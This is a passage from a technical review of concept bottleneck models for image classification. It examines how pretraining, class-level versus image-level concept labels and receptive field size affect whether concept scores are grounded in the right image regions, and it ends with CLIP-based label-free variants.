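*On the Concept Trustworthiness in Concept Bottleneck Models* (Huang, Song and colleagues, 2024) has the broadest comparison of backbones. It opens with a plain CBM that gives "grey forehead" a probability of 86.4% for a photograph of a bird. The saliency map for that score peaks on the bird's underside, and removing the head from the photograph lowers the probability only to 82.7%.

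Their concept trustworthiness score turns the first of these observations into a number. They crop each photograph to the bird and resize the crops so that all birds have a similar size. For each concept that the image's label marks as present, they draw a localisation map and place a box of 90 by 90 pixels around its strongest point. The concept counts as a hit if the labelled position of the relevant body part falls inside the box. If the map for "grey forehead" peaks 100 pixels below the forehead, for example, the box reaches only 45 pixels up and the concept is a miss. The score averages the hits over images and then over concepts:

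S = (1/C) Σ_c (1/|I_c|) Σ_{x ∈ I_c} hit(c, x)

C is the number of concepts, I_c is the set of images with concept c, and hit(c, x) is 1 or 0. For existing CBMs, Huang and colleagues made the maps with Grad-CAM++, a refinement of Grad-CAM that scored highest among the mapping methods they tried.

They ran the test on eight backbones, all starting from ImageNet weights. The ResNets and DenseNets are convolutional networks. DeiT and Swin are vision transformers, which split the image into patches and combine information across them. The table gives trustworthiness scores for three kinds of existing CBM and the model Huang and colleagues propose, followed by species accuracy, all in per cent.

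| Backbone (ImageNet weights) | Plain CBM | Hard CBM | Post-hoc CBM | Proposed model | Species accuracy, plain CBM | Species accuracy, proposed model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 22.6 | 26.4 | 34.1 | 62.8 | 77.2 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-34 | 21.1 | 25.2 | 36.9 | 70.5 | 79.1 | 81.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 18.9 | 20.6 | 40.1 | 67.6 | 79.5 | 82.1 |
| DenseNet-121 | 24.6 | 28.1 | 46.4 | 70.2 | 78.8 | 81.0 |
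| DenseNet-161 | 26.2 | 20.7 | 40.5 | 65.4 | 80.4 | 82.6 |
| DeiT-Ti | 13.7 | 15.8 | 16.2 | 47.2 | 78.3 | 81.4 |
| DeiT-S | 12.4 | 12.9 | 10.7 | 46.3 | 79.6 | 81.5 |
| Swin-S | 11.7 | 10.4 | 12.7 | 42.4 | 81.5 | 83.7 |

Huang and colleagues conclude that most concepts in a plain CBM are untrustworthy, and the scores look even worse compared with chance. If the crops are 224 pixels wide, as is usual for these networks, a box around a random pixel would contain a randomly placed point about 13% of the time. Plain CBMs on transformers score 12% to 14%. Those on convolutional networks score 19% to 26%, but a box always centered on the bird might come close to that.

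Some of the misses may occur because Grad-CAM++ was designed for convolutional networks and may work poorly on transformers. However, the proposed model produces its maps without Grad-CAM++, and its scores are also about 20 points lower on the transformers. This suggests a real difference between the architectures, or at least that positions in a transformer's last layer correspond less closely to positions in the photograph.

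Swin-S gave the plain CBM its highest species accuracy but its lowest trustworthiness score. Among the ResNets, accuracy rose with depth while trustworthiness fell, though both rose from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-161. This pattern suggests that better ImageNet features do not automatically improve grounding. But the networks also differ in depth and design, and Raman and colleagues showed that depth alone can change locality.

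The results in the post-hoc column fit poorly with the case against pretraining. A post-hoc CBM reads an ordinary classifier's features, which should be the most closely tied to the classes. Yet on the convolutional networks it scored 34% to 46%, well above the plain CBM. Training on class-level concept labels may do more harm than training on classes. I would not rely on this explanation, because the two models obtain their concept scores in quite different ways, and the gap could come from how well Grad-CAM++ describes each of them.

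Aysel and colleagues got a worse result for post-hoc CBMs, only slightly better than chance, but they used uncropped photographs and a different kind of map. Some of their heatmaps were plainly wrong, such as one for "blue crown" that highlighted the area around the leg. They tested only one pretraining setup and do not appear to have published a follow-up that varies it.

### What the proposed model gains

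Huang and colleagues suspect that the problem is average pooling, in which a network averages its last feature map over all positions before it scores any concept. This mixes features of the head with features of the tail. Their model replaces average pooling with part-prototypes, an idea from an earlier network called ProtoPNet. The model has 2,000 prototypes, each a learned vector of 64 numbers. It compares each prototype with the features at every position and keeps only the highest similarity, so each prototype's value comes from one place on the map. A linear layer turns the 2,000 values into concept scores. To make a localisation map for a concept, the model averages the similarity maps of the ten prototypes with the largest weights for that concept.

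This helps only if a position on the feature map still corresponds to the same place in the photograph, which deep networks do not guarantee. Three extra loss terms are meant to improve the correspondence.

- Cross-layer alignment compares the last feature map with an earlier one, which lies closer to the pixels. If two positions are similar in the earlier map, they should be similar in the last one as well. The loss is the squared difference between the two tables of similarities, for single positions and for two-by-two windows.
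- Cross-image alignment flips or rotates the photograph and requires the feature map to flip or rotate with it. The loss is ‖f(Aug(x)) − Aug(f(x))‖², where f computes the feature map and Aug is the flip or rotation.
- Prediction alignment finds the centre of each concept's map. It pulls together the centres for concepts about the same body part, and pushes apart the centres for concepts about different parts.

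The averages over the eight backbones show what each step adds.

| Model | Trustworthiness score | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Network without concepts | – | 81.5% |
| Plain CBM | 18.9% | 79.3% |
| Prototypes only | 40.7% | 81.2% |
| With cross-layer alignment | 45.2% | 81.0% |
| With prediction alignment as well | 55.2% | 81.1% |
| With cross-image alignment as well | 59.1% | 81.5% |

The full model matches the species accuracy of a network with no concept layer, which is impressive if the maps are right. The largest single gain, almost 22 points, comes at the step that introduces the prototypes. That step also changes the measuring method, from Grad-CAM++ to the model's own similarity maps, and we can't tell from these figures how much of the gain is due to that change. The later steps all use the same kind of map, so their combined gain of 18 points is more reliable.

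Even those need a check, because prediction alignment acts directly on the maps that the score evaluates. It could move the maps without changing what the concept scores depend on. As Huang and colleagues say, their method uses no location labels, but it does need information about which concepts share a body part.

They checked this by blacking out the relevant part and measuring concept accuracy again, for ten groups of concepts. On intact photographs, the full model predicted concepts about as accurately as the prototype model without the three loss terms. With the part blacked out, the full model's accuracy fell sharply. This is better evidence than the maps, since it shows that the concept predictions depended on the part. However, the comparison leaves out the plain CBM.

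Huang and colleagues tested grounding only on CUB. On skin-lesion photographs and the small images of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, they compared accuracy, and their model beat post-hoc CBMs by about 2 to 4 points. Saralajew and colleagues caution that extra losses in this design encourage a network to keep its features in place but don't guarantee it.

The proposed model used the same ImageNet pretraining as the plain CBM and scored three times as high, so starting from ImageNet does not make poor localisation inevitable. These results don't show whether the ImageNet weights helped or hurt, because the plain CBM might have done better or worse from a different initialisation.

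### Experiments that change the starting weights

No published study appears to have varied only the pretraining of a CBM and then measured grounding. Existing studies cover parts of the question, mostly task accuracy.

ImageNet weights greatly improve species accuracy, as *Subset Feature Learning for Fine-Grained Category Classification* showed. Branson and colleagues made a fuller comparison in 2014 between ImageNet features used unchanged, fine-tuned in one step, and fine-tuned in two steps, and a network trained from random weights. The two-step method first fits the new output layer on frozen features and then trains everything at one learning rate, so that the random new layer doesn't disturb the old ones. They included the random start to separate the benefit of more training data from the benefit of the network's design. These four conditions are also the right ones for testing a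 CBM, but the networks in this comparison had no concept layer.

No comparable result has turned up for concept accuracy, where only the starting weights differ. A gain on class-level labels would mean little anyway.

Freezing the backbone should both hurt and help grounding. A concept layer on frozen features can only combine the features the backbone already has. If none of them usefully represents leg colour, the "grey leg" score has to come from features that correlate with grey legs. Fine-tuning could build the missing leg feature, but with class-level labels or a task loss it could also strengthen the species features, and it is not obvious which would happen first.

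Fine-tuning the backbone and freezing it are both common. Koh and colleagues fine-tuned the whole bird network, whereas *Mixture of Concept Bottleneck Experts* (2026) trains all its models on features computed in advance by frozen backbones, ResNet-18 for small images and DINOv2 for large ones. Training doesn't change these features, so any evidence the backbone mixed together in them stays mixed.

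DINOv2 is self-supervised, meaning it was trained on images without class labels. If ImageNet features harm grounding because of the class labels, a CBM on DINOv2 should be better grounded than one on a supervised backbone. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) builds CBMs on several frozen backbones, including DINOv2, and reports 77% to 80% accuracy on ImageNet across them, so the choice of backbone made little difference to task accuracy. Given Huang and colleagues' results, similar accuracy is no reason to expect similar grounding. DINOv2 also differs from supervised ImageNet networks in its architecture and training images, so even a grounding test on these models would not isolate the effect of the labels.

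### Photographs that are in both datasets

Caltech's warning about photographs that CUB shares with ImageNet gives no number, but the overlap seems to be tiny.

*A Dataset is Worth 1 MB* (2026) searched ImageNet-21K, a 14.2-million-image version of ImageNet, for CUB's 11,788 photographs and found 2 duplicates. Neither was in the paper's own test split of 2,358 images, but both could be in the standard test split of 5,794, where they could change a reported accuracy by at most 0.03 percentage points. The count depends on how well the search recognised cropped or resized copies.

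*Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* gives a more pessimistic estimate for another bird dataset, Birdsnap, which covers 500 North American species. The paper used a neural network to find near-copies of ImageNet training images and describes its counts as a worst case. It flagged 23 of Birdsnap's 2,443 test photographs, or 0.94%. Even if CUB had the same share, and a model classified all of those images correctly only because near-copies were in its pretraining data, its accuracy would be inflated by less than 1 percentage point.

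The actual effect would probably be smaller. On CIFAR-100, a fine-tuned network classified 95.6% of the 229 duplicates correctly, and leaving them out lowered its test accuracy from 87.7% to 87.5%. Accuracies for the same kind of CBM on CUB differ by several points between papers, so shared photographs are a minor worry.

Shared classes matter more for grounding than duplicate photographs do. Even if every duplicate were deleted, the backbone would still have learned to recognise juncos and pelicans from other photographs, and a concept layer could use that knowledge in place of the birds' parts.

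### The experiment that would answer the question

A proper test would take one architecture, such as a ResNet-50, and train the same CBM from four starting points:

- random weights
- standard ImageNet weights
- weights from ImageNet training in which all 59 bird classes carry the single label "bird"
- weights from self-supervised training on the same ImageNet images

Merging the bird classes is better than deleting them, because a backbone that never saw a bird might lack beak features as well as species features, and the two explanations would again be hard to separate. With merged labels, the network sees the same photographs, but training does not reward it for telling a junco from a bulbul. *Subset Feature Learning for Fine-Grained Category Classification* took a related precaution by leaving the species shared with CUB out of one of its Birdsnap pretraining runs.

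Each set of pretrained weights would need to be tested both frozen and fine-tuned. Everything else, including the crops, the concept loss and the label predictor, would stay the same. Repeating the runs with several random seeds would show how much the results vary by chance. At least one set of runs should use image-level training labels, because class-level labels reward recognising the species whatever the starting weights.

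If a randomly initialised network learns little from 4,796 photographs, its concept scores will be close to noise and won't respond to any part of the bird. It would then look badly grounded only because its concept predictions are inaccurate. The comparison should therefore also be made at equal concept accuracy, for instance by training the pretrained models on fewer labelled photographs. Synthetic images also avoid this problem, since small networks can learn simple shapes perfectly without ImageNet pretraining.

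The results would need separate columns for species accuracy, concept accuracy on image-level labels, and grounding. The most direct measure of grounding is the drop in a concept's score from covering the part it describes, minus the drop from covering another part of similar size. Huang and colleagues' keypoint score could serve as a second measure, computed with the same mapping method for all models.

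If ImageNet weights gave a larger difference than random weights at the same concept accuracy, that would mean pretraining helps grounding. If the merged-bird weights gave a larger difference still, pretraining would help overall, but learning to separate bird classes would reduce the benefit. This seems to me the most likely outcome. If all four sets of starting weights gave about the same difference, poor grounding would have to have another cause, most plausibly the concept labels or how much of the photograph each feature covers.

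## How much of the problem comes from the labels, and how much from the backbone's field of view?

A "curved beak" score can depend on the wrong part of a photograph for two reasons. The training labels may not require the network to distinguish the beak from the rest of the bird, or each backbone feature may cover so much of the image that it mixes the beak with the tail and the branch. Saralajew and colleagues varied both factors on CUB by training models on class-level and image-level labels, using backbones whose features cover anything from a 9-pixel square to most of the photograph.

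### Where the two kinds of label disagree

CUB's workers also recorded how sure they were of each answer, from 1 (not visible) to 4 (definite). The two kinds of label agree on only about 82% of image–concept pairs. When Saralajew and colleagues kept only the definite answers, about 55% of the total, agreement rose to just 84%, which suggests that doubtful answers explain little of the disagreement.

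In nearly two thirds of the disagreements, the worker reported a concept that the class-level label marks as absent. This happens when workers report the concept in only a minority of the species' photographs, either because the birds vary or because the workers judge them differently. The remaining cases include concepts hidden in the photograph. *Interpreting Concept Models For Effective Human-Machine Collaboration* (Furby, 2025) gives the example of the mallard, whose males and females share one list of concepts. The list includes the male's white wings and the female's brown upperparts, so it is partly wrong for every mallard.

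Saralajew and colleagues argue that a model that reported only what each photograph shows would match about 82% of the class-level labels. On this view, a model can reach the usual concept accuracy of about 95% only by inferring what is typical of the species. The argument is slightly too strong, because some of the disagreement with the class-level labels comes from workers' mistakes. For example, one worker recorded body and tail concepts for a photograph that shows only a head. A model that was right where the worker was wrong could score above 82%, though it probably wouldn't reach 95% when some of the parts are out of view.

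Accuracy on image-level labels is also a poor test of grounding. A joint CBM trained on class-level labels matched 81.1% of the image-level labels, while one trained on image-level labels matched 80.0%. A model can therefore score at least as well by recognising the species and listing its typical concepts as by learning from each photograph's own labels. The second model's 80.0% is less impressive than it looks, because its AUC was only 64%.

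### How much the true concepts reveal about the species

Saralajew and colleagues trained classifiers on the 112 image-level labels, without the photographs, to find out how accurate a model could be if it used only the concepts. The best one, a small neural network with two hidden layers, identified the species of 37.5% of the test birds. They left class-level labels out of this experiment because a classifier could look up each species from its list of labels.

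Many CBMs exceed 70% on CUB, so the concept labels alone don't account for their accuracy. But 37% is only a reference value, and a model can exceed it for legitimate reasons. A worker's yes-or-no answer doesn't record how red a wing was, but an image model can legitimately use that information. A concept predictor also learns from thousands of workers' answers, so individual errors partly average out, and its predictions may be more consistent than the labels.

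One of the audit's results fits that explanation. A linear probe identified the species of 52.1% of the birds from the rounded concept scores of the joint CBM trained on image-level labels. Those scores are only yes-or-no answers to the same 112 questions, yet they contain more information about the species than the workers' answers do. Averaging may account for some of the difference, but the task loss could also have pushed species information into the scores.

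### Three gaps

Saralajew and colleagues used linear probes to compare a joint CBM with a concept embedding model, both built on a ResNet-18. They define three gaps, each a difference between two species accuracies.

- The bypass gap is the model's own accuracy minus the accuracy of a probe on its concept scores. A large gap suggests that the prediction uses information the scores don't contain.
- The encoding gap is the accuracy of a probe on the soft scores minus that of a probe on the rounded scores. It measures the class information that rounding removes.
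- The embedding gap is the accuracy of a probe on the internal concept vectors minus that of a probe on the scores. It applies only to the concept embedding model.

| Model and labels | Own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores | Probe on vectors | Bypass gap | Encoding gap | Embedding gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, class-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% | – | 3.6 | 0.6 | – |
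| Concept embedding model, class-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% | 75.0% | 7.2 | 0.1 | 5.3 |
| Joint CBM, image-level | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% | – | 1.0 | 5.1 | – |
| Concept embedding model, image-level | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% | 68.6% | 15.3 | 13.5 | 16.3 |

The concept embedding model's vectors contain the information missing from its scores. With image-level labels, a probe on the vectors did slightly better than the model itself, while a probe on the scores did 15 points worse. Since the probe on the vectors did well, a weak probe is unlikely to explain the poor result on the scores.

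The plain CBM's gap of 3.6 points must come entirely from differences between the probe and the label predictor, because the label predictor receives only the concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues interpret the gap as a sign of residual dependence on other pathways, which a plain CBM does not have, though they add that the label predictor had the advantage of training together with the concept scores. If 3.6 points is a typical error for this method, the concept embedding model's gap is modest evidence of a bypass with class-level labels (7.2 points) and strong evidence with image-level labels (15.3 points).

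With class-level labels, the encoding gaps are close to zero, so rounding removes almost none of the class information. This is a problem for the hard models that earlier researchers proposed as a fix for leakage. Rounding can remove the difference between 0.9 and 0.7, but a nearly complete list of a species' concepts still identifies the species.

A check by Saralajew and colleagues also supports this. They rounded the concept embedding model's scores and compared them with each species' class-level list. The closest list differed in only 3.9 of 112 concepts on average, and it belonged to the correct species for 70.5% of the photographs. By comparison, a worker's answers at 82% agreement would differ from the species' list in about 20 concepts. The displayed concepts are therefore close to the class-level list of a single species.

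### Four ways for class information to enter the scores

The audit then examines four design choices that could let species information into the concept scores. Each choice has a usual setting and a constrained one.

- **Receptive field.** A ResNet feature can depend on most or all of the photograph. The constrained setting is a BagNet, a type of network that Brendel and Bethge introduced in 2019, in which each feature depends on a single square patch. The patches here are 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. In an image 224 pixels wide, even the largest covers only about 2% of the area.
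- **Shared features.** Most CBMs compute every concept score from the same feature vector, which favours features that help with many concepts at once. The constrained setting gives each concept its own layers on top of the backbone.
- **Length of the feature vector.** The usual score is w·g(x) = ‖w‖ ‖g(x)‖ cos θ, where g(x) holds the image's features, w is the concept's weight vector and θ is the angle between them. If g(x) doubles in length, every score doubles, although the image matches no concept any better. The constrained setting uses only cos θ.
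- **Task loss.** The usual setting is joint training, and the constrained one trains on the concept loss alone.

In a separate experiment on a standard CBM, images with longer feature vectors had more concept scores at their limits (correlation 0.575). When the researchers used only cos θ, which doesn't depend on vector length, this effect disappeared and concept accuracy barely changed, from 82.8% to 81.6%. But species accuracy fell from 39.8% to 3.4%, and they conclude that the vector's length carries class information.

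Another possible explanation is that a cosine's narrow range, from −1 to 1, makes it harder to train a label predictor for 200 species. The starting accuracy of 39.8% was also far below the 72.6% of the paper's joint CBM, so the effect may differ in a well-trained model.

### What happens when the patches shrink

To compare the other three choices, Saralajew and colleagues built one model whose parts they could exchange. At every position (u, v) in the image, it compares the features for concept i, written zᵢ, with a learned direction pᵢ for that concept. The concept score is the best match anywhere in the image:

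sᵢ(x) = max over (u, v) of cos(zᵢ(u, v), pᵢ)

They trained each version on class-level labels, froze its scores and fitted a linear probe to predict the species from those scores alone. The probe's accuracy therefore measures how much class information the scores contain. Random guessing would be 0.5% accurate.

| Backbone | Concept layers | Training | Concept accuracy | Probe on scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
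| ResNet50 | Separate | Concept loss only | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Concept loss only | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| BagNet, 17 pixels | Separate | Concept loss only | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| BagNet, 9 pixels | Separate | Concept loss only | 76.2% | 15.9% |
| ResNet50 | Shared | Concept loss only | 82.5% | 64.7% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Shared | Concept loss only | 77.2% | 20.6% |
| BagNet, 33 pixels | Separate | Joint | 70.6% | 55.0% |

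Replacing ResNet50 with a backbone limited to 33-pixel patches lowered probe accuracy by 29 points, the largest difference from any single change to a well-functioning model. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the class information in ResNet50's concept scores comes from outside a local patch.

Some of that information may be legitimate. A 33-pixel patch may be too small to show the shape of a wing or the pattern on a back, and a person would also need a wider view to judge those concepts. Concept accuracy fell with every reduction in patch size, as one would expect if smaller patches lost legitimate evidence as well as shortcuts. The drop from 72% to 43% combines both losses, and probe accuracy can't separate them.

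Sharing layers between concepts lowered both concept accuracy and class information, the opposite of the expected effect. This is probably because the model scores concepts by angle. If one patch shows a wing that is both brown and striped, a single feature vector cannot point towards both "brown wing" and "striped wing" unless those two directions are nearly the same. This design therefore needs separate layers to work at all, and the experiment doesn't show how much sharing contributes to the problem in ordinary CBMs.

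The effect of the task loss is easier to interpret because joint training was the only change. With 33-pixel patches and separate layers, joint training raised probe accuracy from 43% to 55% and lowered concept accuracy from 90% to 71%. The task loss therefore makes the concept scores more predictive of species but less accurate as measures of the concepts, even when every feature is local.

Saralajew and colleagues' fully constrained configuration is a BagNet with 33-pixel patches, separate layers, cosine scores and no task loss. Its probe accuracy is 43% with class-level labels and 25% with image-level labels, compared with 37% for the true concepts. They take this as a sign that the scores now carry roughly as much class information as the concept labels do. However, the next test showed that the scores get this information from the wrong places.

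### The head stands in for the tail

Each score in the constrained model comes from one patch, which can be located without a saliency method. Saralajew and colleagues adapted Huang and colleagues' keypoint test, counting a hit when the centre of the patch lay within about 34 pixels of the relevant body part. They tested one model trained on class-level labels and another trained on image-level labels.

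| Body part that the concept describes | Hits, class-level labels | Hits, image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

With class-level labels, the hit rate for head concepts was 4.4 times that for body concepts. With image-level labels, the ratio fell to 1.3. Under class-level labels, any patch that identifies the species helps predict all of its concepts. A bird's head is often the most distinctive part, and the network also used it to predict concepts about the belly, wings and tail.

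This comparison is the best evidence that labels affect grounding, because the photographs, the 112 concepts and the architecture were the same. But training on image-level labels also gave less weight to answers the workers were unsure of, which may account for some of the improvement.

The absolute numbers need more caution. The head's keypoints lie close together, whereas a patch on a large body can be more than 34 pixels from the body's keypoint. The test also covers only concepts that were present, visible and correctly predicted, so it doesn't show where false detections come from.

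Even with image-level labels, localisation remained poor. A random point in the image would be within 34 pixels of a given keypoint about 7% of the time, so the results for tails and legs are no better than chance. A stricter test used pairs of concepts that differed only in the body part, such as a brown wing and a brown crown, and measured how often the patch lay closer to the correct part. This happened 56.9% of the time with image-level labels and 51.9% with class-level labels, compared with 50% by chance.

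### Blurring the evidence

The patch test doesn't work for models whose features cover the whole image, so Saralajew and colleagues also blurred the part each concept describes and measured how far the score fell. As controls, they blurred a random area or an unrelated part. Both models in the table learned from class-level labels.

| Model | Fall when its own part is blurred | Excess over a random area | Excess over an unrelated part | Species prediction changed |
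|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully constrained | 0.437 | 0.355 | 0.153 | 29.1% |
| Concept embedding model | 0.034 | 0.017 | 0.003 | 19.4% |

The constrained model's scores range from −1 to 1 and the concept embedding model's from 0 to 1, so the two rows can't be compared directly. The concept embedding model hardly distinguishes the right part from an unrelated one, which agrees with Raman and colleagues' masking results. Yet blurring changed its species prediction in almost a fifth of cases. A user who looked at the concept scores to find out why would see almost no change in them.

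The constrained model does much better on average, but mainly because of the head. Blurring the head lowered the scores for head concepts by 0.755, while blurring any other part lowered the scores for that part's concepts by only 0.135.

The two models differ in backbone, cropping, training and scoring, so this test can't show that the smaller receptive field caused the better response. Saralajew and colleagues did not report the same test for a ResNet50 version of the constrained model or for models trained on image-level labels.

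### What the sweep can say about pretraining

The audit's appendix gives the crops, learning rates and layer sizes, and shows that the researchers trained the backbones rather than freezing them. It does not name any pretrained weights, so we can only infer where the ResNet50 started. It probably started from ImageNet weights, as most CBM backbones do, because identifying 72% of 200 species after training on 4,796 photographs would be surprising from random weights.

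The sweep compares architectures, so it does not show whether pretraining helped any of them. If all the backbones started from ImageNet weights, it shows how receptive field matters among networks pretrained on the same images. If only the ResNet50 started from those weights, some of the drop from 72% to 43% would be due to pretraining rather than patch size. Saralajew and colleagues warn that changing the backbone may change more than the receptive field, and that they did not test every combination of settings. They describe the results as evidence about how class information enters the scores, not as an exact measure of how much each cause contributes.

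The comparison of label types is less vulnerable to this problem because both models used the same kind of BagNet. Changing the labels shifted the evidence away from the head, whatever weights the BagNet started from.

### Playing cards with and without fixed hands

CUB's class-level labels mark hidden concepts as present and also make the same concepts always appear together, so it is hard to tell which fault causes the problem. Furby and colleagues' playing-card images isolate the effect of the second fault, because every card labelled as present is visible.

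Their concept predictor was a VGG-11, whose final layers draw on the whole image, so it could have used any card to predict any other. But when the cards were dealt at random, most of the relevance fell on the card being predicted. A wide field of view therefore doesn't prevent good localisation when the labels and the mix of concepts are favourable.

Moderate correlations between cards did no visible harm to localisation either. In the version with balanced poker hands, the 1,166 training images of a straight flush showed only 48 combinations of cards, so some cards appeared together far more often than chance. LRP still placed relevance about as well as it did for randomly dealt cards. Localisation failed only in the version with six fixed hands made from 11 cards.

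Even there, two concepts were exceptions, the four of clubs and the four of spades. Furby and colleagues suggest that the network could learn the four of clubs because it appears in two hands with different other cards. That can't be the full explanation, because so does the four of diamonds, and its maps missed the card. With only six hands, a network can recognise the whole hand and predict its cards from that, so the labels allow the network to use the right card but don't require it to.

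The share of a concept's relevance that falls on the right card can overstate how well the concept is grounded. Most of the relevance for the five of clubs fell on that card, but the maps for the five of diamonds and the ten of hearts highlighted it too. The network was apparently using the five of clubs to recognise the hand.

With class-level labels, every image of a species in CUB has the same concept labels, so there is one fixed set for each of the 200 species. Furby found an average correlation of only 0.014 between different CUB concepts. Some pairs are strongly correlated, though, mostly the same colour on different body parts, such as brown underparts and a brown breast. Raman and colleagues' argument about correlated concepts requires only a few such pairs for each concept.

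### The same contrast in chest X-rays

The playing cards are artificial, and Furby and colleagues do not say that their card models were pretrained. Their second experiment used real images from CheXpert, a collection of 224,316 chest X-rays with labels that a program extracted from radiologists' reports. The concepts were 13 findings, such as fluid around the lung (pleural effusion), and the task was to predict whether the X-ray was free of disease. All the concept predictors were DenseNet-121 networks pretrained on ImageNet.

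To imitate class-level labels, the researchers kept only the most common combination of three, four or five findings, so that those findings always appeared together. On one X-ray, a model trained on the three-finding version scored lung opacity at 0.867, pleural effusion at 0.864 and support devices at 0.868, and its three saliency maps were nearly the same. With these labels, the model never had to distinguish a pacemaker from fluid around a lung, even though the two look very different. Models trained on the original image-level labels produced clearly different maps for different findings.

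Radiologists had outlined where some of the findings were, so the researchers could measure how much of the positive relevance fell inside the right outline. Furby reports that for the best-placed concepts this share reached just under 40% with image-level labels and 20% to 30% with the artificial class-level labels. Results varied by finding, and class-level training did better on lung opacity. He gives the same explanation for lung opacity as for the five of clubs, which is that if a model uses one region for every finding, the finding that belongs there will look well grounded.

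These models all started from ImageNet weights, so ImageNet pretraining does not by itself make a network use the same evidence for every concept. But the comparison has other weaknesses. The class-level datasets had fewer images, only 636 in the smallest, and models trained on them had a concept accuracy of 56% to 65%, compared with about 75% for the image-level models, so some of the poor localisation may reflect poor predictions. The maps came from Guided Grad-CAM, which combines Grad-CAM with Guided Backpropagation, which failed the randomisation test on ordinary photographs. That flaw could make maps look too similar, but it would affect both kinds of model.

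Ranking the models by impurity score would have been misleading. Furby found an oracle impurity score (lower is purer) of 0.125 for CBMs on CUB and 0.506 for those trained on CheXpert's image-level labels. The CUB models count as pure because their concept scores reproduce the correlations in their labels almost perfectly, even though their saliency maps cover the whole bird.

Furby and colleagues recommend labelling a concept as present only when the image shows it, and avoiding unintended correlations between concepts. They prefer image-level labels because these make both easier, but they don't consider class-level labels wrong in themselves.

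### Weighing the two causes

The audit's results allow a rough comparison of the two causes by how much class information the concept scores contain. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on those scores.

| Model | Class-level labels | Image-level labels |
|---|---|---|
| Joint CBM, features cover most of the image | 69.0% | 57.2% |
| Fully constrained, 33-pixel patches | 42.8% | 25.2% |

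Changing the labels lowers the figure by 12 to 18 points, while changing the model lowers it by 26 to 32. By this measure the field of view seems to matter more, but the comparison favours it because the models differ in more than receptive field. The joint CBM also had a task loss, used a different backbone and was given photographs that were not cropped to the bird.

The labels seem to matter more than the backbone's field of view in determining where in the image the evidence comes from. With patches kept at 33 pixels, replacing the class-level labels more than doubled the hit rate for body concepts. In the card and X-ray experiments, the maps changed when the labels did, even though the backbone stayed the same. No published result shows a comparable improvement from reducing the receptive field alone.

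Most plausibly, a wide field of view lets the network use shortcuts, and training on class-level labels encourages it to. A small field of view blocks shortcuts that combine distant parts of the image, but the network can still predict the tail from a patch of the head. Good labels make shortcuts much less useful, and the results with randomly dealt cards suggest that such labels can be enough even when the network sees the whole image. A direct test on birds would be to train the ResNet50 version of the constrained model on image-level labels and blur one part at a time.

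CUB's image-level labels can't settle the question because they are noisy and a network can still predict most of them by recognising the species. Training on them therefore reduces the advantage of relying on the bird's head but doesn't eliminate it, which may be why tail and leg concepts remained at chance.

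## What changes when the concepts come from CLIP or another vision-language model?

Most image datasets lack even noisy concept labels like CUB's. Since about 2023, many researchers have built CBMs without such labels by using a vision-language model (VLM), a network trained on images paired with text. The best-known VLM, CLIP, has an image encoder and a text encoder that output vectors in a shared space. The cosine similarity between a photograph's vector and the vector for "a curved beak" roughly measures how well the phrase fits the photograph.

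A vision-language model can supply the backbone's features, the concept labels, or both. It can fail at one and not the other, because good features don't make up for wrong labels.

### Concept directions in a frozen backbone

Yuksekgonul, Wang and Zou introduced the post-hoc CBM, the design that Aysel and colleagues tested on CUB, in 2023. It keeps the backbone's weights fixed and scores an image x for concept k by vₖ · f(x), where f(x) holds the image's features and vₖ is the direction for that concept. The scores then go to a linear layer, usually with a penalty that pushes most of its weights to zero.

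Aysel and colleagues could find the directions from CUB's own labelled photographs. When a task's own images have no concept labels, the example images often come from another dataset, such as Broden, which has labels for colours, textures, objects and parts. If the backbone is CLIP's image encoder, the text vector for the concept's name can serve as the direction, without any example images.

### A concept list from a language model, scores from CLIP

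Oikarinen, Das and colleagues introduced the label-free CBM in 2023. It works with any image backbone. The concept list comes from asking a language model such as GPT-3 which visual features help to recognise each class, then filtering the answers. CLIP scores every training image against every concept. A linear layer on top of the frozen backbone learns to reproduce those scores, and a second, sparse linear layer learns to predict the class from them. After training, the model no longer needs CLIP.

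LaBo ("Language in a Bottle") omits the first linear layer and predicts the class directly from CLIP's similarity scores, so CLIP has to run on every new image.

Language models sometimes suggest concepts that no photograph could show. In *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations*, De Santis, Tong and colleagues (2026) found "warm to the touch" among the concepts suggested for photographs of skin lesions.

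### Why the names may not matter

In both designs, a linear layer produces the concept scores and another linear layer uses them. Let W_c be the matrix that turns features into concept scores, and W_f the matrix that turns scores into class totals. Then

W_f (W_c f(x)) = (W_f W_c) f(x) = W f(x)

Together, the two layers compute a single linear map W of the features, just as a linear probe on the backbone would. *Rethinking Concept Bottleneck Models* (Tapli, Bouniot and colleagues, 2026) calls this the linearity problem.

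Suppose a backbone has only two features, a and b, and the best linear probe for some species computes 3a + b. The concept layer computes "red wing" as a + b and "curved beak" as a − b. The label predictor can recover the probe exactly by adding twice the red-wing score to the curved-beak score, since 2(a + b) + (a − b) = 3a + b. It could do the same if the two scores had unrelated names, or if they were almost any other two linear combinations of a and b.

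The label predictor can reproduce a probe exactly if every row of the probe's matrix W is a weighted sum of rows of W_c. This holds for every possible probe if W_c has as many independent rows as the backbone has features. W_c⁺W_c is then the identity matrix, where W_c⁺ is the pseudoinverse of W_c, so the label predictor can use the weights W_f = W W_c⁺. To reproduce every probe, a concept list needs at least as many entries as the backbone has features, but a list that long can still fall short because near-synonyms add few independent rows. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features. The two concept lists that Tapli and colleagues used on ImageNet100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, were both longer than that, with 4,751 entries from GPT-3 in one and 2,500 random strings in the other.

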